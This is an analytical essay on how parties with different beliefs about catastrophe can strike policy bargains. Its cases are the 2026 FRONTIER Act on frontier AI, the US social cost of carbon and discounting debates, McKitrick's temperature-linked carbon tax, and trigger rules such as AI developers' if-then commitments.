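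Describing this negotiation as a bargain between different credences is therefore an inference. The two sponsors may well have had similar views of the danger but different interests. A single national standard is valuable to AI companies whatever the risk of catastrophe, and state politicians have reasons unrelated to AI for defending state powers. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). If the parties differ on the danger as much as their leaders' rhetoric suggests, opposition driven by opinions about catastrophe would probably follow party lines more closely. Some Massachusetts lawmakers told Trahan they were worried about data privacy laws.

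The override also differs from the concession in the running example, which concerned an unrelated subject. Overriding state safety laws removes some of the protection against catastrophe that the concerned side is bargaining for. Bullock, who works on catastrophic AI risk at the Institute for Law & AI, was most worried about losing laws that states had yet to write. He expected the dangers to become harder to deny as models improve, and states to respond with laws that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Someone who doesn't expect the dangers to become more obvious would think the override does the public little harm, so the parties' credences may affect how much they value both the concession and the precaution.

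### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a commission of House Democrats thought it fell short of "the enormity of the moment". Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because its override of state laws reached too far. He thought replacing state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones would be a very reasonable compromise, but expected courts to read the draft as overriding much more, possibly including laws that protect children from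 chatbots.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It left out the draft's sections on schools, jobs and research, and changed the terms of the trade.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
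| Length of the override | three years | no end date |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | protected if they report a violation of federal law | no protection |

The bill also allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a frontier model for a limited period after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

On balance, the concerned side seems to have got better terms. The override is narrower, though permanent. Bullock, who had thought the draft's whistleblower protection added little to existing state laws, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". His comment is among the endorsements in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Her office chose favourable quotations, but praise from people who had criticised the draft is still some evidence that the terms improved. Public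 Knowledge, an advocacy group, also opposed the draft because of its override and later endorsed the bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

Obernolte's reasons for agreeing to these terms are not public. Under the bargaining model, one possible explanation is that his fallback had become worse. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argued that without legislation, officials would keep dealing with dangerous models case by case and on doubtful legal authority. For someone who dislikes heavy-handed regulation, the alternative to a bill was therefore this kind of intervention rather than no regulation. The simplest explanation, which could also be true, is that the sponsors listened to seven weeks of comments and found changes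 that required Obernolte to give up little.

### Objections to the bill

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a timing problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The override would take effect immediately, but the private auditing market meant to replace the state rules would take years to build. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, also wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. With an immediate override, the concerned side would concede first and receive the precaution later. In the running example, a concerned party that conceded 20 units would have done better to refuse the deal if the precaution then arrived at less than 22% of its promised strength.

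The group also objects that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweigh its dangers. That judgement requires assuming, at least implicitly, some probability of catastrophe. The bill leaves the first decision to the developer, using the developer's own probability, and the Secretary of Commerce can overrule it only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary when Bullock wrote, had generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns. A party worried about catastrophe should place less value on the power to suspend models if it expects a sceptic to hold that power.

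### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed only one action after the bill's introduction, its referral to two House committees. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing AI models. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor.

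Obernolte and Trahan could reach an agreement, but they could not ensure that Congress would pass it. Both are fairly junior, and neither seemed to have the support of their party's leaders. President Trump also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions assume that the negotiators can carry out their agreement. When a president or a committee chair can block the deal, that person's fallback matters too. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority, so those talks included someone who could bring a bill to a vote.

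The November midterms changed the fallback. Axios had reported in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the basis for legislation. They won, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes their plans for new AI legislation. Their win should make them less willing to trade away state laws, as in the lower rows of the fallback table. But Trump can still veto their bills, so their chance of acting alone before 2029 is small unless he changes his mind.

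Optimism about the election may have contributed to the delay, as in Yildiz's model, though a crowded calendar and the president's opposition would explain it just as well. The next presidential election could now give both sides the same reason to wait. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argued on 1 December that Democrats cannot wait until 2028. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

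## How climate economists averaged their disagreements into a carbon price

In 2010, the US government averaged the results of three rival models to set an official price on carbon emissions. Federal agencies generally have to show that the benefits of a new rule justify its costs. For rules that reduce emissions, they need the *social cost of carbon*, which is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. If the social cost is $21 a tonne, preventing a million tonnes of emissions is worth $21 million.

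Until then, agencies had chosen their own figures. In 2008 the Department of Transportation proposed a rule that used $7 a tonne and counted only damage within the United States, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary estimates of $40 and $68 for worldwide damage. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes how twelve agencies and White House offices replaced these with a common set.

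### Three models with equal weight

The group used William Nordhaus's DICE model, Chris Hope's PAGE and Richard Tol's FUND. All three convert emissions into warming and warming into economic losses, but they differ greatly in the second step. In DICE, losses rise with the square of the temperature increase and include an allowance for climate catastrophe based on a survey of experts. In PAGE, a catastrophe becomes more likely once warming passes an uncertain threshold. FUND does not include catastrophes, and it counts some gains from mild warming, such as better crop growth.

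The group ran all three models with the same range of estimates for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, the same five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, and the same three discount rates (explained below). It did not change the modellers' assumptions about damage. The runs produced 45 probability distributions, which the group merged into one for each discount rate, giving every model and scenario equal weight. The table shows the average estimates for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars.

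| Model | 5% discount rate | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9 | $28 | $42 |
| PAGE | $7 | $30 | $49 |
| FUND | −$1 | $6 | $14 |
| Equal-weight average | $5 | $21 | $35 |

At 3%, none of the models gives a figure close to $21. A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $25 a tonne would be worthwhile according to DICE and PAGE, but not according to the average, which FUND's low estimate pulls down. At 5%, geometric pooling of the dollar figures would be impossible because FUND's figure is negative, meaning that an extra tonne is slightly beneficial.

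The group considered giving the economic scenarios different probabilities but found too little information to do so rigorously, so its equal weights did not mean that it thought the models equally good. When it had a reason to prefer one option, it used that option instead of averaging. For example, it had four candidate distributions for the climate's response to carbon dioxide and adopted the one with a basis in climate theory, which also best allowed for very strong warming.

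### What the group declined to average

A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of future gains and losses. $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $7.60 today at a 5% rate, $52 at 3%, and $85 at 2.5%. Much of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes decades or centuries after it is emitted, so the rate can matter more than the choice of model.

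Economists often build the rate from three parts:

discount rate = ρ + η · g.

Here ρ is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of climate economics, thought it wrong to favour one generation over another and set ρ at only 0.1%. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus argued from the returns people actually get on investments and arrived at a long-term rate of 4.5%, according to *Discounting Disentangled*.

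In 2009 the group averaged estimates made at different discount rates. One of its interim values, $19, was the midpoint between $5 at a rate of roughly 5% and $33 at roughly 3%. In 2010 it stopped averaging across rates because, it said, economists had no consensus on the right one, and it published a separate figure for each rate: $5, $21 and $35. It added a fourth figure, $65, for unusually severe damage. This was the 95th percentile of the pooled estimates at 3%, and it mainly reflected the PAGE model, whose own 95th percentile averaged about $112.

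The first three figures average $20, so another round of averaging would hardly have changed the central figure of $21. But it would have hidden that the estimate varied sevenfold with the discount rate.

Although the group published several values, it still had to decide whose views to include. It relied mainly on market interest rates. It accepted that ethical arguments could support rates from 1.4% to 3.1%, but found the lower end hard to justify, partly because Stern's assumptions seemed to imply that people should save 93% of their income. His rate therefore fell outside the published range. The lowest rate in that range, 2.5%, was itself an average of 2.2% and 2.8%, which came from two statistical models of how interest rates change.

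### Weitzman's gamma discounting

The economist Martin Weitzman had already proposed a way to average the discount rates themselves. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), he used a survey in which he had asked 2,160 economists by email what rate to apply to projects against climate change. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, report that the answers ranged from −3% to 27%. The mean was about 4% and the standard deviation about 3%.

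Weitzman averaged discount factors instead of discount rates. The discount factor is today's value of a dollar received in t years, which is e<sup>−rt</sup> at a discount rate of r. Suppose one economist favours a rate of 1% and another favours 7%. For $1,000 in a hundred years, the first would pay $368 today and the second 91 cents. The average is $184, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. Averaging the two rates would give 4%, and a value of $18.

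The choice is again between linear pooling, which averages the discount factors, and geometric pooling, which averages the rates. Averaging the rates is geometric because the discount factor at the average rate is the geometric mean of the individual factors.

The survey answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values, which gave the method its name. If the rates have mean m and standard deviation s, the average discount factor after t years is

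(1 + t s²/m)<sup>−m²/s²</sup>.

The effective discount rate at time t is the rate at which this average is shrinking:

m / (1 + t s²/m).

If all the economists agreed, the standard deviation s would be zero and the discount rate would stay at the mean, m, forever. With m at 4% and s at 3%, the rate falls quickly.

| Years from now | Effective rate in that year | $1,000 today, averaging factors | $1,000 today, averaging rates |
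|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | 1.9% | $262 | $135 |
| 100 | 1.2% | $123 | $18 |
| 200 | 0.7% | $48 | $0.34 |

The 1.2% rate applies only from one year to the next about a century from now. The average rate over the whole century is 2.1%.

The rate falls because economists with high rates soon have almost no influence on the average. In the two-person example, the economist at 1% contributes 99.8% of the average value after a century. If the other economist had answered 27% instead of 7%, the average would still be $184. The sceptical party's credence has just as little effect on a linear pool of 20% and 0.12%.

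At very long horizons, one extreme answer can dominate the average. At a discount rate of −3%, $1,000 in two hundred years is worth about $403,000 today. One such answer among 2,160 adds $187 to the average, nearly four times the $48 in the table. The formula avoids this only because a gamma distribution contains no negative rates. An official who used the raw answers would have to decide whether to exclude some, and that decision could affect the result more than all the remaining answers.

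The United Kingdom, France and Norway adopted the idea anyway and use falling discount rates for long-term projects, according to *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016). The British rate starts at 3.5% and falls to 1% after 300 years. The paper also shows that the method has no general justification in the standard economic theory of how people value consumption over time and under risk.

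### Disagreement about facts or about ethics

More basically, Freeman and Groom point out that nobody knows what the 2,160 economists thought Weitzman was asking. The phrase "real interest rate" suggests a forecast of market returns, but the mention of climate change may have led them to consider what we owe future generations. He also invited them to go with their gut feeling. The right way to combine their answers depends on which question they were answering.

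If the answers were ethical judgements, asking more economists would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Freeman and Groom think that, in that case, Weitzman's average is defensible but contentious. The median is an obvious alternative, since it would win a majority vote under plausible conditions. For a gamma distribution with the same mean and spread, the median is about 3.3% at every horizon, so $1,000 a century from now is worth a little under $40 today.

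If they were forecasts of future interest rates, every economist was estimating the same quantity, and their errors should partly cancel out. The remaining uncertainty about the true rate is then much smaller than the spread of opinion. For n independent and unbiased forecasters, the average rate up to year H is approximately

m − s²H/(2n).

With 2,160 independent experts, the discount rate over a century falls by only 0.002 percentage points. But economists read the same papers, so their opinions are far from independent. Freeman and Groom also consider the case where the survey contains no more information than 12 independent experts. Even then, the average rate over four hundred years is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting.

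On one older estimate of damages, gamma discounting gives a social cost of about $16 per tonne of carbon, while the 12-expert calculation gives about $5. The same answers from economists could therefore produce carbon prices that differ threefold, depending on what the economists meant.

The two parties in the running example disagree only about facts, so in principle they could learn more by consulting extra forecasters, but only if those forecasters had information of their own. A large survey of experts who have all read the same arguments about AI may provide no more information than very few independent experts would.

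### Why economists and philosophers both chose 2%

A later survey by Drupp and his colleagues (2015) separated facts from ethics by asking 197 experts on discounting separately for their values of ρ and η, their forecast of growth, and the overall discount rate they would recommend. Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and Groom (2023) then surveyed philosophers who had worked on discounting, in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, so the results reflect the views of a small group of specialists.

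The philosophers strongly supported a rate of 2%, which most of the economists also backed. When the researchers put each group's views on the parts of the rate into an updated version of DICE, the model produced climate policies in line with the United Nations' climate targets. But the two groups differed on how to include ethics in the calculation. One philosopher thought it acceptable, and sometimes required, to care more about people closer to us, a view that is hard to express in a single rate for everyone.

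This kind of agreement is useful when a government needs a rate now, but new evidence may end it. One expert might reach 2% with ρ at zero, η at 1 and growth at 2%. Another might assume the same growth and also reach 2%, but with ρ at 1% and η at 0.5. If both then learn that growth will be only 1%, the first should recommend 1% and the second 1.5%. A government that had recorded only their agreement on 2% would not know why their recommendations now differed or how to revise the rate.

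### How little later governments had to change

The common figure let agencies price carbon without reopening the dispute between the modellers, and it helped them in court. In a 2008 ruling on fuel-efficiency standards, a federal appeals court rejected the government's decision to count the benefit of lower emissions as zero. EPA began pricing carbon after that ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2016 another appeals court upheld the Department of Energy's use of the common figure in a rule on commercial refrigerators.

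The number changed repeatedly. In 2013 the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon ran newer versions of the same three models, which raised its central estimate for emissions in 2050 from $45 to $71. The larger changes came under new presidents. In the table below, all the estimates except the 2019 ones are for emissions in 2030, and none is adjusted for later inflation.

| Published | Estimate per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
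|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $50 | 2.5% | worldwide |
| 2019 | $8 to $1 | 3% to 7% | United States only |
| 2021 | $89 | 2.5% | worldwide |
| 2023 | $140 to $380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | worldwide |

The first Trump administration disbanded the interagency group in 2017 but kept similar models and assumptions. It changed whose damage counted and which discount rates to use, and an official could make both changes without disputing anything about the climate. A few years earlier, the central value was $37 at a discount rate of 3%, according to *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon*, a technical assessment of the government's method. Counting only American damage cut it to about $8 at the same rate, and also raising the rate to 7% cut it to $1.

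Averaging settled only the disagreement between the three models. The group used its judgement to decide the other two questions, which mostly determined the later figures. It gave its reasons, but anyone who saw only $21 or $37 could not tell how much the figure depended on those two decisions, or that one model's estimate of the damage was less than a third of the average.

The Biden administration restored the earlier estimates in 2021, adjusted for inflation. EPA's 2023 revision used newer research and lower discount rates. The research alone raised the estimate at a 2.5% discount rate from $89 to $140. In guidance that year, the White House budget office recommended 2% for long-term effects, the rate that economists and philosophers had both supported.

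In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group again, but this time his officials did not publish a lower number. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies that the federal government no longer had a uniform estimate. He instructed them not to put a dollar value on emissions, even where the law required them to measure the quantity, and expected the exceptions to be "few to none". Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that Clark's memo revoked a value of $190 a tonne.

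Clark argued that the uncertainties were too great, and that agencies would end up weighing speculative dollar figures against more concrete costs. Some of the uncertainties he listed, such as future growth and the choice of discount rate, are real and also appear in the 2010 document. He also questioned whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, but the evidence on that is far stronger. His argument resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using estimates of AI risk, and has the same weakness. An agency that leaves climate damage out of its total gets the same result as one that values it at zero, and zero is harder to defend than any of the models' averages at a 3% discount rate.

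Friedman quotes the economist Michael Greenstone, an early advocate of the carbon price, saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. The old number was less factual than that implies, because part of it always depended on how much the government cared about foreigners and future generations. But the old method at least made officials state those choices as numbers that others could check.

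The omission soon affected major decisions. In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and it expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares EPA's analyses of the standards and the repeal. In 2024 EPA estimated that its newest vehicle standards would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion. In 2026 it estimated that repealing the standards would bring net benefits in three of four scenarios, with results across the four ranging from a loss of $180 billion to a gain of $920 billion. The 2026 analysis left out damage to the climate and to health from air pollution, and it made different assumptions about fuel prices and tax credits, so the totals are hard to compare.

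By a rough calculation, the added emissions would do about $66 billion of damage at a carbon price of $8 a tonne, far less than the repeal's best-case gain. At $190 a tonne, the same emissions would do about $1.6 trillion of damage, more than the gain in any scenario. This ignores when the emissions occur, but accounting for timing would not close so large a gap.

The EPA repealed most of its standards for power plants in September. Economists outside government still put a dollar value on the damage. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated in November 2026 that the climate and health benefits lost through the two repeals would be more than five times the savings.

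In his 2025 order, President Trump also objected that the social cost of carbon had no basis in legislation, and he was right about that. Congress could have set a method, a discount rate or a minimum price by law, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress still could. Because it never did, each new president could replace or abandon the figure without persuading anyone who had agreed to the previous one.

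## Hedging: a carbon tax tied to measured temperature, and other trigger rules

The official carbon price changed with each new president because officials chose it. The economist Ross McKitrick proposed that a government instead adopt a small tax on carbon emissions and a formula that raises the tax if the atmosphere warms and lowers it if the atmosphere cools. The parties have to agree on the formula, but not on how much warming to expect.

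### How the temperature-linked tax works

McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, sets the tax at $20 per tonne of carbon for each degree Celsius by which the three-year mean temperature of the tropical troposphere exceeds its 1979–1998 average. He chose this layer, roughly the lowest 15 kilometres of the atmosphere near the equator, because climate models predict that greenhouse gases will warm it faster than the surface and that other influences, such as the sun, will affect it much less. In 2007 the excess was 0.18 degrees in one satellite record and 0.29 in another. Their average, 0.235, gave a starting tax of $4.70 per tonne of carbon, or about $1.30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, since burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

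The climate models of the time predicted that this region would warm by 0.2 to 1.2 degrees a decade, which would raise the tax by $4 to $24 a decade. If the climate cooled instead, as a few solar scientists expected, the tax would fall to zero within two decades.

A sceptic can sign because they expect the tax to stay low. McKitrick, a sceptic himself, thought the best carbon tax was zero and expected his formula to eventually produce that rate. Someone who trusts climate models can sign because they expect the tax to rise, and a company planning a power plant cares more about the tax over the plant's lifetime than about this year's rate. McKitrick adds in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* that companies could trade contracts on future tax rates, so anyone with a better climate forecast could profit from it.

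McKitrick and Lee (2017), in *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*, modelled how people with different expectations about warming would vote. Wider disagreement reduces support for a fixed tax, but in their model the temperature-linked tax wins a majority however much voters disagree. It also withstands some dishonest voting.

If the two sides differ only about how much warming to expect, both want a high tax if the world warms quickly and a low one if it doesn't. So although each side expects the formula to work in its favour, the tax need not be the kind of bet that fails the no-betting test, which only moves money or influence from one party to the other.

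### Noise, delay and the starting rate

The economist Robert Murphy doubted that the two sides could agree on a formula. In his critique on the energy blog MasterResource, he argued that the tax has to start low to win over sceptics, then rise steeply at the first sign of warming to win over people who fear a catastrophe. But temperatures also vary naturally. A steep formula would overreact to a brief warm spell, and a gentle one would leave the tax far too low if natural cooling hid the underlying trend for five years.

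In the satellite data reported in Spencer (2026), the tropical lower troposphere averaged 0.92 degrees above its 1991–2020 mean in 2024 but only 0.29 degrees above it in 2025. With a one-year average, McKitrick's formula would have cut the tax by $12.50 in a single year. He recommends averaging over one to three years, which reduces the noise but makes the tax slower to respond to a real change.

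Sudden warming is just as hard to interpret. In November 2026 the world was more than 2 degrees warmer than before industrialisation, eight years earlier than climate models had predicted, according to an Associated Press report in Mongabay's *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026). A concerned party would take this as a warning, but a sceptical party could reasonably wait to see whether the heat lasts.

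Other critics worried that the tax would rise too late because the climate responds slowly to emissions. McKitrick replied in The Christian Science Monitor's *Let policy follow science* that the ocean is the slow part, and that learning late is better than never learning. Later research partly supports him. *Steering the Climate System* (Mattauch, Millar and colleagues, 2018) found no substantial lag between emissions and warming, and *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2020) found that most economic models assume far too long a delay. But even if the climate responds quickly, the harm isn't reversible, because much of the carbon dioxide people emit while the tax is low will stay in the air for centuries.

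McKitrick also told Murphy that his own tax was a "near approximation to doing nothing", since he expected it to start low and taper off. Murphy (2010), in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises*, countered with a tax that starts at $100 a tonne and falls whenever temperatures lag behind the models' forecasts. Both taxes respond to evidence, but they differ in who bears the losses while the evidence comes in, which the parties would have to settle by bargaining.

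Nearly two decades of data now allow a rough test of the original formula. From January 2024 to May 2026, the tropical anomaly in Spencer's table averaged 0.53 degrees, which gives a tax of $10.70 per tonne of carbon. On McKitrick's cooler baseline it would be somewhat higher. The tax would therefore have at least doubled, although sceptics had hoped it would fall to zero. It would still be only $3 to $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with the US government's last official value of $190. Most of that gap comes from the multiplier of 20, which McKitrick chose so that the starting rate would match a typical 2005 estimate of climate damage. If that estimate was too low, temperature readings cannot correct the multiplier.

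Aldy (2017) prefers scheduled reviews to a formula because nobody can list in advance every condition that should change the tax. Under his "structured discretion", the president would recommend an adjustment every five years, after three government departments analysed the newest evidence on climate damage, the tax's economic cost and what other countries were doing. The reviews would let officials correct the multiplier, but they would also let a president who rejects the evidence ignore it.

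### A trigger rule in the running example

The simplest trigger rule puts a precaution fully into effect if a specified signal appears, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the signal is the warning sign from the bargaining example, which has a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is 18, just above the 17 the sceptical party needs, so the signal would raise that party's credence to 2.12%.

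For a party with credence p, the expected gain from acting only on the signal is

500 · 0.9p − 10 · (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The first term is the catastrophe loss avoided, and the second is the cost of the precaution multiplied by the probability of having to take it.

| Expected gain over no policy | Concerned party (20%) | Sceptical party (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution now | +90 | −9.4 |
| Precaution only on the signal | +87.8 | +0.03 |
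| Same, but late action works half as well | +42.8 | −0.24 |

The concerned party keeps nearly everything it wanted, and the sceptical party now gains very slightly by signing instead of losing. The sceptical party sees only a 5.1% chance that it will ever have to pay, and thinks that a signal, if it appears, will be a false alarm 49 times out of 50. Signing is still worthwhile for it because the situation behind a real alarm would be so costly. The rule also passes the no-betting test, because both parties would gain at any shared credence above 0.113%.

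The sceptical party's margin is tiny, however. If waiting for the signal makes the precaution more than about 5.5% less effective, it expects to lose and refuses the deal. A more reliable signal could make the deal acceptable again. If late action works half as well as early action, the likelihood ratio has to be about 35 instead of 17, so the signal can give a false alarm only 2.6% of the time.

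### The value of waiting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives *option value*. It is zero for the concerned party, which would take the precaution even if the signal didn't appear, because its credence would still be about 2.6%. A group that has pooled its credences linearly to 10.06% expects to gain 40.3 units by acting at once and 43.9 by waiting for the signal, so its option value is 3.6 units. That advantage disappears if the delay reduces the precaution's effectiveness by more than 8%.

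William Nordhaus and David Popp estimated in 1997 that resolving the uncertainties about global warming sooner would be worth $1 billion to $2 billion for each year gained. About three quarters of the value of better knowledge came from learning how much damage warming does and how much it costs to cut emissions. A tax that responds only to temperature would not adjust to new findings about either, which is another argument for Aldy's reviews.

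Waiting can also be a mistake when both choices are hard to undo. A factory built to meet a strict emissions rule is wasted if the rule proves unnecessary, but emissions released while policymakers wait are just as permanent. For AI, a sceptical party will stress the companies and research that an early rule might destroy, and a concerned party will reply that extinction is irreversible.

### Deciding with a set of credences

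The parties could also use a rule that works with the whole range of their probabilities, from 0.12% to 20%, instead of combining them into one. Three such rules are common.

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved if the group had known which credence was right. At strength x, the precaution has a regret of 90(1 − x) if 20% is right and 9.4x if 0.12% is right. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.905, where the regret is 8.5 units.

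A group that maximises its *worst-case expected value* judges each policy by the credence that gives it the lowest expected value. Here that credence is always 20%, so the group adopts the precaution at full strength. Under a *unanimity* rule, the group keeps the status quo unless a change has higher expected value at every credence in the range, so it does nothing.

Adding the trigger rule to the available policies changes two of these results.

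| Rule | Without a trigger rule | With a trigger rule | If late action works half as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | strength 0.905 now | trigger rule | strength 0.905 now |
| Worst-case expected value | full strength now | full strength now | full strength now |
| Unanimity | no policy | trigger rule | no policy |

The trigger rule's largest regret is only 2.2 units when the signal comes in time. When late action works half as well, that rises to 47.2, and minimax regret favours acting now. Choosing among these rules is no more neutral than choosing between linear and geometric pooling. Minimax regret depends almost entirely on the highest credence in the range. The strength would fall only from 0.905 to 0.90 if the sceptical party reported zero, but to 0.61 if the concerned party reported 5% instead of 20%.

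### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making*, a method that the RAND Corporation developed, starts from a proposed plan rather than a probability. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions under which it fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. The decision-makers wait until then to consider how likely the remaining failures are.

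In 2010, Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND described applying the method to a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan became very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, if climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and if less rain soaked into the ground. Allowing the agency to adapt its plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. The best plan they describe combined some early action with a trigger rule and eliminated more than 80%. The agency would expand its groundwater storage and water recycling immediately, monitor supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and storm-water capture only if it foresaw shortages.

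The same approach works for the running example. The uncertain quantities are the probability of catastrophe and how much of the precaution's effect remains after waiting. The table shows the values for which the trigger rule is better than both acting immediately and doing nothing.

| Effect that survives the wait | Probabilities at which the trigger rule is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11% to 16.2% |
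| 75% | 0.15% to 5.6% |
| 50% | 0.23% to 3.4% |
| 25% | 0.48% to 2.4% |
| 0% | none |

If waiting does not reduce the policy's effect, the trigger rule is the best choice for most probabilities between the two parties' estimates. If waiting halves the effect, the rule is best only in a narrow range that includes neither party's estimate. The parties might therefore do better to study how quickly a government could stop a dangerous AI project, which engineers and lawyers can test with exercises, than to continue debating the probability of catastrophe.

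### If-then commitments

The main AI version of a trigger rule is the *if-then commitment*, described in Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require. Once a model has that capability, the developer must have the safeguards ready or delay releasing the model. For example, the capability could be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the safeguard could be security strong enough to keep the model from being stolen. Karnofsky stresses that companies and governments can adopt such rules without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. They only have to agree on what they would do if the capability appeared.

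By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. A group of prominent researchers proposed a similar blueprint for governments, matching possible conditions to policy responses. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out the resemblance.

The companies have kept some of these commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had promised for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out. The safeguards therefore took effect on less evidence than a rule requiring proof would have needed.

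The companies have also loosened the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because it thought that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on.

That reasoning fits the running example. If a company's pause removes only a twenty-fifth of the risk, because rivals keep going, it saves at most 40 of the 1,000 units that a catastrophe would cost. A pause that costs 10 units is then worthwhile only to a party that puts the probability of catastrophe above 25% (10 divided by 40), so even the concerned party would not pause. But a company that can rewrite its own trigger when complying becomes expensive has given the other parties very little. An if-then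 commitment is useful as a compromise only if someone else can enforce it, and preferably it should bind competitors too.

### Triggers based on the cost of compliance

A trigger need not depend on evidence of danger. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) describes a proposal by two writers who tend to disagree about AI regulation, one favouring significant intervention and the other a lighter touch. Under their *automatability trigger*, legislators pass a safety law now, but it takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. The side that wants regulation agrees to wait, and in return the other side commits to regulating later.

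One example of a trigger rule is a ban on exporting AI models with certain dangerous capabilities. The ban would begin about a month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can tell which models it covers. The system would have to make each kind of error at most 1% of the time, cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every company on fair terms.

In the running example, this lowers the threshold instead of raising the sceptical party's credence. At its credence of 0.12%, the sceptical party supports the precaution once the cost falls from 10 units to below 0.6. The parties don't have to agree on what any warning sign means. However, automation may reduce the cost of paperwork and testing far more than the cost of a delay, and delay is often what a concerned party most wants. Dangerous capabilities might also arrive before compliance becomes cheap. LawAI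 acknowledges that nothing in its example forces the Secretary to make the finding, so an administration opposed to regulation could postpone the law for years.

### Radical Optionality

A trigger works only if someone can detect the signal and act on it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. They recommend reporting requirements for companies, protection for whistleblowers, government capacity to test models before release, legal definitions that officials can update, and better security for the models. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but slow innovation very little.

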